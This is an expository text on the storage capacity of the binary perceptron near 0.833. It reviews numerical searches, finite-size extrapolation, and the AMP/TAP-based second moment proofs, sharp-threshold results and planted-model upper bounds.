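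Schröder and Urbanczik (1998), in *Comment on "Finite Size Scaling in Neural Networks"*, tested the assumption directly. If it held, the storable fraction at a fixed load would only rise with N at loads below the capacity and only fall at loads above it. At load 0.8, they found that the fraction both rises and falls as N grows. At load 17/21, or about 0.810, it was 0.6660 ± 0.0007 for N = 21 and 0.6696 ± 0.0020 for N = 42. This increase is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence on its own, but a capacity of 0.796 would require a decrease, and they measured none.

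We now know that the capacity is 0.8331, so the fraction at load 0.810 tends to 1 as the number of weights grows. At 42 weights it was still 0.67 and had barely begun to rise. The fit failed because exhaustive search can only reach sizes too small to show the behaviour near the capacity.

Nadler and Fink identified a problem with a common extrapolation method. Many experimenters took the load at which half of the pattern sets can be stored and extrapolated it linearly in 1/N. If the storable fraction at the capacity is not ½, this load approaches the capacity like $N^{-1/\nu}$, which is slower than 1/N when $\nu$ is above 1, so a linear fit in 1/N gives the wrong limit.

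### Searching without trying everything

Schröder and Urbanczik reached 42 weights by discarding large groups of weight vectors at once. Their search sets the weights one at a time, forming a binary tree. At each node it checks whether the remaining weights could complete a solution if they could take any real value between −1 and 1, a linear programming problem that the simplex algorithm solves quickly. If they could not, no choice of ±1 can succeed, and the search skips that branch. Near load 0.8 the running time grew roughly as $2^{N/3}$, a factor of about 16,000 at N = 42, compared with $4\times10^{12}$ vectors for a full enumeration. This speed let them run at least 30,000 trials per data point.

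Milde and Kobe (1997), in *An exact learning algorithm for autoassociative neural networks with binary couplings*, used a simpler test. They assumed that every unset weight would add the largest possible amount to each pattern's sum. Suppose there are ten weights, seven are set, and one ±1 pattern has a partial sum of −5. The last three weights can raise it to at most −2, so the search can discard all eight completions. This method, called branch and bound, is exact because it discards only vectors that cannot reach the required margin. At N = 25 it examined at most 8% of the tree, and sometimes only 0.0001%. The time to find one solution at load 0.5 grew like $2^{0.46N}$.

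Milde and Kobe studied networks of 4 to 40 neurons, with 10,000 instances at the small sizes and 100 at the largest. They added patterns until the best achievable margin became negative, then interpolated between the last positive and the first negative value to estimate the capacity. A parabola in 1/N gave these limits:

| Patterns | Extrapolated capacity |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.834 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.832 |
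| ±1, even number of neurons | 0.827 |

A network with an even number of neurons has an odd number of weights per neuron, so ±1 patterns produce no ties. With an odd number of neurons, the best margin could be exactly zero over a range of loads, which gave two estimates of the capacity. A parabola also did not fit the data for these sizes. The Gaussian data instead had a ripple that repeated every six sizes. Milde and Kobe attributed it to their interpolation, since the capacity is close to 5/6 and the number of patterns must be a whole number.

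They also followed Krauth and Opper's approach, which extrapolates the best margin to infinite N at each load and then finds the load where the extrapolated margin reaches zero. For Gaussian patterns, that load was 0.833.

These results are very close to the true value, but Milde and Kobe had no theory to justify a parabola, and they acknowledged that their systems still showed strong finite-size effects. All three pattern types must have the same limit, so the spread of 0.007 between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the match in the third decimal. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, a later review, concluded that Milde and Kobe's work and a 1998 computation by Bouten, Reimers and van Rompaey appeared to confirm 0.833.

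### Does the spread disappear?

All these extrapolations assume that $M_N/N$ converges to a single number as $N$ grows. Kanter and Shvartser (1993), in *The binary perceptron and general aspects of non-self-averaged quantities*, used simulations and an analytical argument to suggest that it might not. On their account, the capacity could vary between pattern sets by an amount that does not vanish at large $N$, so no average over instances would describe a typical one.

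In the exact results above, the standard deviation of the Gaussian capacity falls from 1.41 with one weight to 0.59 with three, but three sizes are too few to show whether it tends to zero. The proof that Shmalo completed shows that, for Gaussian patterns, $M_N/N$ converges in probability to 0.8331, so the spread vanishes as $N$ grows.

### When a search stops early

An exact search can show that no solution exists. A heuristic search examines only promising weight vectors, so it can show that the patterns are storable by finding a solution, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Milde and Kobe considered this the main disadvantage of the heuristic methods, which other researchers had applied to networks of up to about a thousand neurons.

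The estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 came from searches of this kind. Amaldi and Nicolis (1989), in *Stability-capacity diagram of a neural network with Ising bonds*, used simulated annealing and tabu search. Simulated annealing accepts some harmful changes at random and gradually stops doing so. Tabu search forbids undoing recent moves. The loads at which such methods succeed give only a lower bound on the capacity at that size, and the bound can be far too low if solutions are hard to find.

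## Proving that patterns can be stored below the predicted load

In 2018 Ding and Sun proved that a binary perceptron can store its patterns at every load below the replica value $\alpha^*\approx0.8331$, with a probability that stays away from zero as N grows. They used the second moment method, which fails on the plain count of solutions because the solutions of each problem tend to point toward a random direction specific to that problem. They therefore ran an algorithm on the patterns to find this direction, then counted only the solutions that tend toward it, averaging over the randomness that remains in the patterns after the algorithm runs. This partial count is enough for a lower bound on the capacity, because the patterns can be stored if even one solution exists. The proof assumed an inequality about an explicit function of one variable, and Shmalo verified that inequality in 2026.

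### The TAP equations

We want the direction of the mean solution, the vector $m$ whose entry $m_i$ is the average of weight $i$ over all solutions. The TAP equations are self-consistent equations for $m$, given one particular set of patterns. David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Robert Palmer derived the original version in 1977 for a spin glass.

The equations need a second vector, $n$, with one entry per pattern. The entry $n_\mu$ is the quantity $p_\mu$ from Mézard's cavity argument: the density, at $\kappa$, of pattern $\mu$'s scaled sum over the solutions. It is large when many solutions only just satisfy the pattern, and it measures how hard the pattern pushes on the weights. With

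$$F(h)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-q}}\,\frac{\varphi(X)}{\Psi(X)},\qquad X=\frac{\kappa-h}{\sqrt{1-q}},$$

the TAP equations are

$$n_\mu=F(h_\mu),\qquad h_\mu=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i g_i^\mu m_i-(1-q)\,n_\mu,$$

$$m_i=\tanh H_i,\qquad H_i=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_\mu g_i^\mu n_\mu-d\,m_i,\qquad d=\frac1N\sum_\mu F'(h_\mu).$$

Each line subtracts a correction term. In the first, $\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i g_i^\mu m_i$ is pattern $\mu$'s sum, averaged over the solutions. The cavity argument uses $h_\mu$, the average without pattern $\mu$ imposed. Imposing the pattern removes every solution whose sum is below $\kappa$, which raises the average by exactly $(1-q)n_\mu$. At the capacity, where $1-q=0.436$, a pattern with $h_\mu=0$ has $n_\mu=1.21$, so imposing it raises the average from 0 to 0.53, and the correction term subtracts this 0.53.

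The correction $d\,m_i$ removes the effect of a weight on itself. Weight $i$ shifts each pattern's sum by $g_i^\mu m_i/\sqrt N$, which changes $n_\mu$ by $F'(h_\mu)g_i^\mu m_i/\sqrt N$. Together, these changes add $d\,m_i$ to the sum for $H_i$, because the squares of the pattern entries average to 1. At zero margin, $d$ is close to $-\psi(1-q)$, or −1.12 at the capacity. It is negative because a pattern's push on the weights weakens as the pattern becomes better satisfied.

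For fixed $m$ and $n$, the TAP equations are linear in the patterns. Huang explains that if we knew the correct $m$ and $n$ in advance, we could condition on these equations and the patterns would remain Gaussian, making the moments of the number of solutions easy to compute. But $m$ and $n$ depend on the patterns in a complicated way, and at the time nobody had proved that the equations have a solution or that it is unique. Ding and Sun therefore worked with approximate solutions that depend explicitly on the patterns.

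### Approximate message passing

*Approximate message passing* (AMP) solves the TAP equations by iteration. Start with $n^{(0)}=0$ and set every entry of $m^{(1)}$ to $\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the overlap from the replica equations. Then, for $s=1,2,\dots$, compute

$$n^{(s)}_\mu=F\big(h^{(s)}_\mu\big),\qquad h^{(s)}_\mu=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i g_i^\mu m^{(s)}_i-b^{(s)}n^{(s-1)}_\mu,$$

$$m^{(s+1)}_i=\tanh H^{(s+1)}_i,\qquad H^{(s+1)}_i=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_\mu g_i^\mu n^{(s)}_\mu-d^{(s)}m^{(s)}_i,$$

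where $b^{(s)}=1-\frac1N\sum_i(m_i^{(s)})^2$ and $d^{(s)}=\frac1N\sum_\mu F'(h_\mu^{(s)})$. Each correction multiplies the vector from one step earlier.

That delay is what makes the iteration predictable. The algorithm uses the same patterns at every step, so its vectors become correlated with the patterns, and the corrections cancel the effect of this correlation. We can check this for the first step. Let $a_\mu=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i g_i^\mu$, which are independent standard normal variables, so that $h^{(1)}_\mu=\sqrt q\,a_\mu$. Each entry $g_i^\mu$ contains a share $a_\mu/\sqrt N$ of this sum, and the rest of it is independent of $a_\mu$. In the next half-step, these shares contribute

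$$\frac1N\sum_\mu a_\mu F(\sqrt q\,a_\mu)\;\to\;\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[zF(\sqrt q\,z)\big]=\sqrt q\;\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[F'(\sqrt q\,z)\big]$$

to every $H_i^{(2)}$. The right side is the limit of $d^{(1)}m^{(1)}_i$, so the correction removes it. What remains is Gaussian with variance $\frac1N\sum_\mu(n^{(1)}_\mu)^2\approx\alpha\,\mathbb E[F(\sqrt q\,z)^2]$, which is $\psi$ by the second stationarity equation of the replica calculation.

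Erwin Bolthausen, and separately Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari, proved that the cancellation continues at later steps. Their theorem, known as *state evolution*, describes AMP exactly in the limit of large N, provided that the number of steps stays fixed as N grows. It gives three facts that the proof needs:

- The entries of $h^{(s)}$ are distributed like a Gaussian with variance $q$, and those of $H^{(s)}$ like a Gaussian with variance $\psi$.
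- The inner products between vectors from different steps converge to constants that do not depend on the particular patterns.
- Later steps change the vectors less and less.

The vectors $m^{(s)}$ converge quickly. Each step multiplies the squared distance between successive vectors by at most the left side of the de Almeida–Thouless condition, which is about 0.54 at the capacity. Ten steps therefore reduce it by a factor of at least about 500.

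At the capacity, the variance is $\psi=2.58$, so the median of $|H_i|$ is 1.08, and $\tanh 1.08\approx0.79$. Half of the weights should therefore each have the same sign in about 90% or more of the solutions.

### What AMP leaves random

Ding and Sun fix what a bounded number of AMP steps, $t$, has revealed about the patterns and treat the rest as random. AMP uses the patterns only through sums such as $\sum_i g_i^\mu m_i^{(s)}$, and the vector in each sum depends only on earlier sums. So the patterns, given the algorithm's history, are still Gaussian random numbers subject to linear equations. There are about $t(M+N)$ equations for $MN$ numbers. With 1,000 weights, 833 patterns and 20 steps, that is roughly 37,000 equations for 833,000 numbers, which leaves more than 95% of the randomness.

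Patterns with very low $h_\mu$ cause one difficulty. In the exact TAP equations, the mean sum is $h_\mu+(1-q)F(h_\mu)$, which is always above $\kappa$. After finitely many steps the iteration still has a small error, which for a few patterns can push the mean sum below $\kappa$, where no value of $h_\mu$ satisfies this formula.

Ding and Sun repaired these patterns with a version of Kim and Roche's procedure. They set aside a tiny fraction of the weights before running AMP and chose them in stages by weighted majority, giving more votes to the patterns with the largest shortfall. They proved that, with probability at least 1/10, this raises every pattern's mean sum above $\kappa$ by a fixed margin. The reserved weights stay fixed for the rest of the argument.

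### The conditional first moment

Ding and Sun next count only the weight vectors $w$ whose inner products with all the AMP vectors are almost the same as those of the final $m$. In particular, $\frac1N\sum_i w_im_i$ must be close to $q$. Such a vector looks like a random draw in which each weight is independently +1 with probability $(1+m_i)/2$.

The number of such vectors follows from the entropy of a ±1 variable with mean $\tanh H$, which is $\ln(2\cosh H)-H\tanh H$. Averaging it over $H=\sqrt\psi\,z$ and integrating by parts shows that there are about $e^{N\mathcal H_*}$ of them, with

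$$\mathcal H_*=\mathbb E\ln\big(2\cosh\sqrt\psi\,z\big)-\psi(1-q).$$

At the capacity, $\mathcal H_*$ is 0.344, compared with $\ln2\approx0.693$ for all weight vectors. With 1,000 weights, the restriction keeps about $10^{149}$ of the roughly $10^{301}$ vectors.

Now take one of these vectors and ask for the probability that it satisfies every pattern. It equals $m$ plus a remainder of squared length $N(1-q)$, so its scaled sum with pattern $\mu$ is

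$$h_\mu+(1-q)n_\mu+\sqrt{1-q}\;u_\mu.$$

The $u_\mu$ come from the part of the patterns that AMP has not revealed. They are independent standard normal variables except for a few linear constraints. The important one, $\sum_\mu n_\mu u_\mu\approx0$, comes from the equations for $H_i$.

A change of probability measure handles this restriction. Lower the mean of every $u_\mu$ by $\sqrt{1-q}\,n_\mu$, so that the sums are centred on $h_\mu$. This does not alter any probability conditional on the restriction, because the density changes by a factor that depends only on $\sum_\mu n_\mu u_\mu$. Pattern $\mu$ is now satisfied with probability $\Psi(X)$. Among the cases where all patterns are satisfied, the sums have moved back up to an average of $h_\mu+(1-q)n_\mu$, so the restriction holds typically. Before we require the patterns to be satisfied, however, the shifted variables meet the restriction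 only with density about $e^{-N\psi(1-q)/2}$, and we have to divide by this. The probability is therefore about $e^{N\mathcal P_*}$, with

$$\mathcal P_*=\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi(X)+\frac{\psi(1-q)}2.$$

Adding the two exponents gives $\mathcal H_*+\mathcal P_*=\mathcal G$, the replica formula for the typical entropy. Given the direction in which solutions are biased, their average number is therefore about $e^{N\mathcal G}$. At the capacity, the two exponents are 0.344 and −0.344, so $\mathcal G=0$.

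Ding and Sun also discard any solution whose pattern sums have an unusual distribution. This removes so few solutions that the exponent does not change, and it lets them control the sums when they analyze pairs of solutions.

### The conditional second moment

The second moment counts pairs of solutions. Each vector in a pair equals $m$ plus a remainder, and $\lambda$ is the overlap of the two remainders, scaled so that $\lambda=1$ when the vectors are identical. The overlap of the vectors themselves is $q+(1-q)\lambda$. At the capacity, two typical solutions have an overlap of 0.56, which corresponds to $\lambda=0$. $\lambda$ cannot go below about −0.42 (an overlap of 0.38) because both vectors must agree on most of the weights whose $m_i$ is close to ±1.

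The restrictions fix every other inner product, so $\lambda$ is the only variable left. Without the restrictions, as Huang notes, the calculation would have a separate variable for each inner product with an AMP vector, and nobody knows how to solve it in general.

The expected number of pairs with a given $\lambda$ is at most about $e^{N(2\mathcal G+\mathcal S(\lambda))}$, where $\mathcal S$ compares the pairs at $\lambda$ with the square of the first moment. It has three parts:

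$$\mathcal S(\lambda)=\mathcal H(\lambda)+\mathcal P(\lambda)+\mathcal A(\lambda).$$

- $\mathcal H(\lambda)$ measures how many pairs of weight vectors have this $\lambda$. It is largest, and equal to zero, at $\lambda=0$.
- $\mathcal P(\lambda)$ measures how much more likely both vectors are to satisfy all patterns than if they were unrelated.
- $\mathcal A(\lambda)$ is a correction, never positive, for the fact that the sums of both solutions must still obey the linear equations that AMP imposed.

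Let $\nu$ be a standard normal variable restricted to values above $X$. It describes the sum of the first vector, which already satisfies its pattern. The exponent of the probability that both vectors satisfy everything, before the correction $\mathcal A$, is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi(X)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi\!\left(\frac{X-\lambda\nu}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}\right)+\frac{\psi(1-q)}{1+\lambda},$$

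and subtracting $2\mathcal P_*$ gives $\mathcal P(\lambda)$.

Conditioning on the AMP vectors cancels the kind of upward slope at $\lambda=0$ that made the plain second moment method fail. The middle term of the formula has slope $\psi(1-q)$ there, or 1.12 at the capacity, because a second vector satisfies the patterns more easily if it resembles the first. The last term, which exists only because of the conditioning, has slope $-\psi(1-q)$. The two slopes cancel exactly, so $\lambda=0$ can be the maximum.

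### The condition on the one-variable function

At the capacity, $\mathcal S$ is zero at both $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$. Ding and Sun assumed in 2018 that $\mathcal S(\lambda)$ is negative everywhere else. If it were positive at $\lambda=0.5$, for example, the average number of pairs with overlap 0.78 would be exponentially larger than the square of the average number of solutions. The second moment method would then fail again, though solutions might still exist. Ding and Sun remark that their moment bound cannot hold without this assumption.

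In the 2025 journal version, the condition also includes a requirement at each of the two zeros. The first is that $\mathcal S''(0)$ is negative. Differentiating the formulas twice gives

$$\mathcal S''(0)=\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[h'(X)^2\big]-\frac{(1-q)^2}{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{sech}^4(\sqrt\psi\,z)\big]},$$

where $h=\varphi/\Psi$ as in the stability test of the replica method. This is negative exactly when the replica-symmetric solution passes the de Almeida–Thouless test. At the capacity it is about −0.28.

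The second requirement is that $\mathcal S$ has a positive slope as $\lambda$ approaches 1 from below, which rules out large numbers of pairs of nearly identical solutions. The number of ways to change a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of a solution's weights has an exponent of order $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Such a change moves each scaled sum by an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which could violate a fraction of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the patterns, so the probability that all of them stay satisfied has an exponent of order $-\sqrt\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, this decrease in probability outweighs the number of possible changes. The slope at $\lambda=1$ is infinite, which can be proved without a computer.

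Under the condition, pairs near $\lambda=0$ contribute a constant multiple of the squared first moment. Identical pairs contribute $e^{N\mathcal G}$, a fraction $e^{-N\mathcal G}$ of the squared first moment. At load 0.82, $\mathcal G$ is about 0.014, so with 1,000 weights this fraction is about one in a million. At the capacity, the fraction would not shrink as $N$ grows, so the argument needs a load strictly below $\alpha^*$.

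The proof ends by applying the second moment inequality to the restricted count $\tilde Z$. Given the AMP history, $(\mathbb E\tilde Z)^2/\mathbb E[\tilde Z^2]$ is at least $1/C$ for some $C$ that does not grow with $N$, so a solution exists with positive probability.

The condition only needs to hold at $\alpha^*$. The function $\mathcal S$ varies continuously with the load, so the bound also holds at loads slightly below the capacity. Deleting patterns cannot destroy a solution, so the result extends to all lower loads. Most of the proof works for any margin, and only a few steps use $\kappa=0$.

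### From positive probability to near certainty

The argument cannot give a probability close to 1. The repair of the low patterns is only guaranteed to succeed with probability 1/10, and even when it succeeds, the ratio $\mathbb E[\tilde Z^2]/(\mathbb E\tilde Z)^2$ is bounded but does not tend to 1. Typical pairs have $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt N$, so $N\lambda^2$ is of order 1 and the correlation between the two vectors changes the probability by a constant factor.

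Sharp-threshold theorems show that the probability of a solution drops from near 1 to near 0 over a range of loads that shrinks to zero as N grows. This rules out a gradual transition, in which a fixed share of pattern sets would remain unsolvable over a whole range of loads below 0.833. A positive probability of a solution would not rule this out by itself.

Xu proved the first such theorem, for ±1 patterns. He included each of the $2^N$ possible patterns independently with a small probability $p$, and showed that increasing $p$ by a factor of only $1+(\ln\ln N)^{-1/10}$ is enough to raise the probability of having no solution from near 0 to near 1. This factor tends to 1 so slowly that it is still about 1.9 with a million weights. The theorem therefore shows that the transition becomes sharp as $N\to\infty$, but gives no useful estimate of its width at realistic sizes.

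The proof that the transition is sharp is by contradiction. If the transition were gradual, then by a general theorem of Hamed Hatami there would be a small *boosting set*, a fixed set of patterns that makes the problem almost certainly unsolvable. Flipping the signs of the weights or reordering them gives an equivalent problem, and these symmetries can turn any small set of random patterns into any other, except for a small fraction of the entries. Adding a few random patterns would therefore have the same effect as adding the boosting set, so the transition would be sharp, which contradicts the assumption.

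Xu's theorem did not apply directly to Ding and Sun's result, because Ding and Sun used Gaussian patterns. Nakajima and Sun closed the gap with a different method that covers both Gaussian and ±1 patterns. It starts from a bound on the effect of adding one pattern, which Michel Talagrand had proved for both kinds. If at least $e^{\delta N}$ weight vectors satisfy the patterns so far, the probability that a new random pattern leaves less than a fraction $e^{-w}$ of them is at most $e^{-w/C}$, where $C$ depends on $\delta$ and $\kappa$, and $w$ lies in a range that grows with $N$.

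The members of a set of size $e^{\delta N}$ cannot all be bunched together, so $k$ vectors drawn at random from it almost always differ from one another in at least a fixed fraction of the weights. Their sums with the new pattern are then far from perfectly correlated, and the largest of the $k$ sums is very likely to be of order $\sqrt{\ln k}$. It is therefore rare for all $k$ vectors to fail the pattern, which would be common if only a tiny fraction of the set satisfied it.

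Since one pattern rarely changes the logarithm of the number of solutions by much, this logarithm stays close to its mean, with fluctuations much smaller than N, as long as the number is exponentially large. The sharp threshold then takes two more steps:

1. Suppose that solutions exist with probability at least $\varepsilon$ at some load $\alpha'$, and consider a slightly lower load $\alpha$. With probability at least about $\varepsilon/2$, there must be at least $e^{\delta N}$ solutions at load $\alpha$ for some small $\delta>0$. If there were fewer, the remaining $(\alpha'-\alpha)N$ patterns would almost certainly eliminate them all, because each new pattern halves the average number.
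2. The logarithm of the number of solutions is nearly the same for almost all pattern sets. If it is at least $\delta N$ in a fixed share of them, it is nearly that large in almost all of them. Solutions therefore exist at load $\alpha$ with probability close to 1.

Applying this to Ding and Sun's theorem at a load $\alpha'$ between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^*$ shows that solutions exist with high probability at every load $\alpha$ below $\alpha^*$. A sharp-threshold theorem alone would not be enough, because it does not determine where the threshold is, or even whether its location converges as N grows.

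### Other kinds of patterns

The universality theorem of Nakajima and Sun, which gives Gaussian and ±1 patterns the same capacity, covers many other distributions too. The entries must be independent and identically distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. They must also be subgaussian, which means that for some constant $v$ and every real $t$,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{t\xi}\le e^{v t^2/2},$$

where $\xi$ is one entry. This rules out distributions in which very large values are too common. Gaussian and ±1 entries satisfy it, as does any bounded distribution with the right mean and variance. An entry with exponential tails does not, so the theorem does not cover it.

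The proof uses the central limit theorem to compare different pattern distributions. The estimate for adding one pattern bounds the effect of any single pattern, which controls the error in this comparison. As a result, the lower bound that Ding and Sun proved for Gaussian patterns also holds for the ±1 patterns of Krauth and Mézard's associative memory.

### Small loads

Talagrand proved that at small loads the typical entropy equals the replica formula, a stronger result than the existence of solutions. His proof uses an interpolation that gradually transforms the perceptron into a simpler system. *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities* (Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, 2022) gives a new proof by computing the first and second moments conditional on the AMP vectors. Bolthausen had developed this conditioning method for a spin glass at about the same time as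 Ding and Sun developed theirs for the perceptron.

Their theorem covers a broad family of models in which a function $U$ between 0 and 1 scores each pattern's scaled sum. The binary perceptron is the case where $U$ is 1 at or above $\kappa$ and 0 below it. The proof requires a bound on certain variances, which holds, for example, if $U$ is 0 outside a bounded interval. The theorem therefore covers a unit that accepts only sums between −1 and 2, which Talagrand's results do not cover.

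The conditioning is unnecessary when the average $\mathbb E[\xi U(\xi)]$ over a standard normal $\xi$ is zero, as in the symmetric binary perceptron, because $q$ and $\psi$ are then both zero and the ordinary moments are enough. The average is 0.19 for the interval from −1 to 2 and 0.40 for the binary perceptron at zero margin, so the conditioning is necessary in both cases.

Bolthausen and colleagues obtained both upper and lower bounds on the number of solutions because, at small loads, they could carry out the full optimisation over inner products with the AMP vectors. Nobody has managed this near the capacity. Ding and Sun avoided the full optimisation by discarding some solutions, but an upper bound has to account for every solution.

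## Proving that patterns cannot be stored above the predicted load

The mean number of solutions gives an upper bound of 1 on the capacity, which is too high because rare pattern sets with very many solutions inflate the mean. Leaving these sets out of the average gives better bounds. Altschuler and Tikhomirov left out the sets whose real-valued solutions fill an unusually large part of the sphere and obtained a bound of 0.847. Huang fixed the average of the binary solutions before counting them and reached the predicted value of 0.8331. Huang's proof assumed that a certain function of two variables is never positive, and Shmalo verified this in 2026.

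### The 0.847 bound by random rotation

Krauth and Mézard outlined the argument for the upper bound of 0.847 before anyone had proved the formula for the volume of the spherical solution region. Altschuler and Tikhomirov completed the argument using Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof of that formula.

As in the earlier estimate, after a random rotation each corner of the cube lies in the region of real-valued solutions with probability equal to that region's share of the sphere. For almost every pattern set, this share is close to $e^{N\mathcal F}$, where $\mathcal F$ is the spherical formula. Altschuler and Tikhomirov discarded the other pattern sets, whose total probability tends to zero. Rotations do not change the region's volume, so the rotation argument still applies to the remaining sets. Their mean number of binary solutions is about $e^{N(\ln 2+\mathcal F)}$, which tends to zero if $\mathcal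 F<-\ln 2$.

The spherical formula is a minimum over $q$, so any single $q$ gives an upper bound on it. At $q=\tfrac12$ and zero margin, the average logarithm in the pattern term is −1, as it was for binary weights. Therefore

$$\mathcal F\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\alpha\;=\;\frac{1-\ln 2}{2}-\alpha .$$

The right side falls below $-\ln 2$ when $\alpha$ exceeds $(1+\ln2)/2\approx0.84657$. The true minimum is at $q\approx0.504$, and using it lowers the bound only to about 0.84655.

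At load 0.847, the right side is −0.6936, which is 0.0004 below $-\ln 2$. Altschuler and Tikhomirov give this gap as 0.002, an arithmetic slip, but any positive gap is enough for the proof.

The argument uses only the volume of the region, so it still averages over the region's orientation relative to the cube, and rare orientations contribute most of that average. In almost every problem, the entries of the mean of all the real-valued solutions follow a bell curve. In the rare problems that dominate the average, these entries are more even in size, with a mean absolute value of about 0.58 instead of 0.56, so the region lies closer to the cube's corners. At load 0.84 with 1,000 weights, the mean number of binary solutions is still about 700, although the replica formula already gives a negative entropy. Closing the gap from 0.8466 to 0.8331 requires controlling the direction of the solutions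 as well as the volume they occupy.

### Why the count cannot be restricted

Ding and Sun controlled the direction by counting only the solutions with prescribed inner products with the vectors of approximate message passing (AMP). A proof of an upper bound cannot discard the other weight vectors, because some of them could be solutions. The full count has a separate variable for each inner product, and there are many of these variables because a good approximation requires many AMP steps.

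Huang instead conditioned on a single pair of vectors $(m,n)$ that solves the TAP equations exactly. The calculation then depends on only two inner products, regardless of the accuracy required. In the actual problem, however, the patterns are drawn first and determine $(m,n)$.

### Planting a TAP solution

The *planted model* reverses the order:

1. Choose $m$ and $n$ with the entries that the replica calculation predicts. The values $H_i=\operatorname{artanh} m_i$ should look like a sample from a normal distribution with variance $\psi$, and the values $h_\mu=F^{-1}(n_\mu)$ like one with variance $q$.
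2. Draw Gaussian patterns conditional on the TAP equations holding at $(m,n)$.

Once $m$ and $n$ are fixed, the TAP equations are linear in the patterns, so the patterns remain Gaussian. Up to small errors, their entries are

$$g_i^\mu=\frac1{\sqrt N}\left(\frac{h_\mu m_i}{q}+\frac{n_\mu H_i}{\psi}\right)+\tilde g_i^\mu ,$$

where $\tilde g$ is Gaussian noise with no component along $m$ or $n$. With 1,000 weights, the term in brackets shifts each entry by about 0.03, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. These tiny shifts add up coherently over all the weights and make $m$ the average solution.

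Researchers who study random constraint problems more often plant a solution by fixing one weight vector and drawing patterns that it satisfies. This favours pattern sets with many solutions, the same sets that make the plain average misleading. Huang avoided this by planting the average of the solutions and giving it the typical profile.

To transfer results back to the original model, Huang proved that for any event $A$ that depends on the patterns,

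$$\mathbb P(A)\;\le\; C\,\sup_{(m,n)}\,\mathbb P_{m,n}(A)^{1/2}+o(1).$$

Here $\mathbb P_{m,n}$ is the probability in the planted model, $C$ does not grow with $N$, and the supremum is over all pairs $(m,n)$ with nearly the right profile. So an event that is exponentially rare in every such planted model is also rare in the original model.

Huang, Andrea Montanari and Huy Tuan Pham used a similar inequality for a spin glass whose TAP solution was already known to be unique. For the perceptron, Huang had to prove uniqueness, which is the hardest part of the argument.

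### The Kac–Rice formula

The link between the two models is the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the average number of zeros of a random function. In one dimension, for a random smooth function $f$, it is

$$\mathbb E[\text{number of zeros}]=\int \mathbb E\big[\,|f'(x)|\;\big|\;f(x)=0\big]\;p_x(0)\,dx ,$$

where $p_x$ is the probability density of $f(x)$. The slope appears because a steep function passes through the neighbourhood of zero quickly. Without this factor, the formula would give too little weight to steep crossings.

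For example, let $f(x)=a+bx$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables. The density of $f(x)$ at zero is $1/\sqrt{2\pi(1+x^2)}$. Given that the line crosses zero at $x$, the slope $b$ is normal with variance $1/(1+x^2)$, so its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi(1+x^2))}$. Multiplying the density by this average gives $\frac{1}{\pi(1+x^2)}$, which integrates to 1, as it should because a random line crosses zero exactly once.

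Choosing $x$ first and then drawing a line that crosses zero there is a planted model. The formula also shows that weighting each planted line by its slope recovers the original distribution of lines.

For the perceptron, the zeros to count are the points where the gradient of the *TAP free energy* vanishes. This is the function

$$\mathcal T(m,n)=\sum_i \eta(m_i)+\sum_\mu \ln\Psi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i g_i^\mu m_i+(1-q)n_\mu}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)+\frac{1-q}{2}\sum_\mu n_\mu^2 ,$$

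where $q=\frac1N\sum_i m_i^2$ and $\eta(x)$ is the entropy of a ±1 variable with mean $x$. The TAP equations are the conditions for its gradient to be zero. At a pair with the predicted profile, $\mathcal T/N$ equals the replica entropy $\mathcal G$.

In this case the absolute slope becomes $|\det\nabla^2\mathcal T|$, the absolute determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. The average number of TAP solutions in a region $R$ is

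$$\mathbb E[\text{number in }R]=\int_R\mathbb E_{m,n}\big[\,|\det\nabla^2\mathcal T|\,\big]\;p_{m,n}(0)\;d(m,n),$$

where $\mathbb E_{m,n}$ is the average in the planted model and $p_{m,n}$ is the density of the gradient at $(m,n)$. Huang took $R$ to be the set of pairs with nearly the predicted profile.

Now let $A$ be an event. If $A$ occurs and $R$ contains at least one TAP solution, then the number of solutions multiplied by the indicator of $A$ is at least 1. The probability of this is therefore at most the same integral with the indicator of $A$ inside the planted average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

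$$\mathbb E_{m,n}\big[|\det\nabla^2\mathcal T|\,\mathbf 1_A\big]\le \mathbb E_{m,n}\big[|\det\nabla^2\mathcal T|^2\big]^{1/2}\;\mathbb P_{m,n}(A)^{1/2}.$$

The transfer inequality follows from three facts:

- With high probability, $R$ contains a TAP solution.
- The average number of TAP solutions in $R$ is $1+o(1)$.
- In the planted model, the root-mean-square of the determinant is at most a constant times its mean absolute value.

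The determinant bound lets us replace the root-mean-square with the mean. The remaining integral is then the average number of TAP solutions, which is close to 1.

### Existence, uniqueness and the determinant

After many steps, AMP reaches a pair $(m,n)$ at which the gradient of $\mathcal T$ is small. If there is also enough curvature, the gradient has an exact zero nearby. Huang minimised $\mathcal T$ over $n$ and proved that the resulting function of $m$ is strongly concave near the AMP output. It therefore has exactly one maximum there, which is a TAP solution.

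Huang proved concavity by bounding the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix. The proof writes that eigenvalue as a maximum over one vector and a minimum over another, then applies Gordon's comparison theorem, which Stojnic had used for real weights. The comparison uses only the randomness that remains in the patterns after AMP. The resulting bound is sharp.

**Uniqueness.** The usual way to count the zeros of a random gradient is to calculate the average determinant with random matrix theory. Huang avoided this calculation, which for the perceptron would lead to a complicated optimisation that may be intractable.

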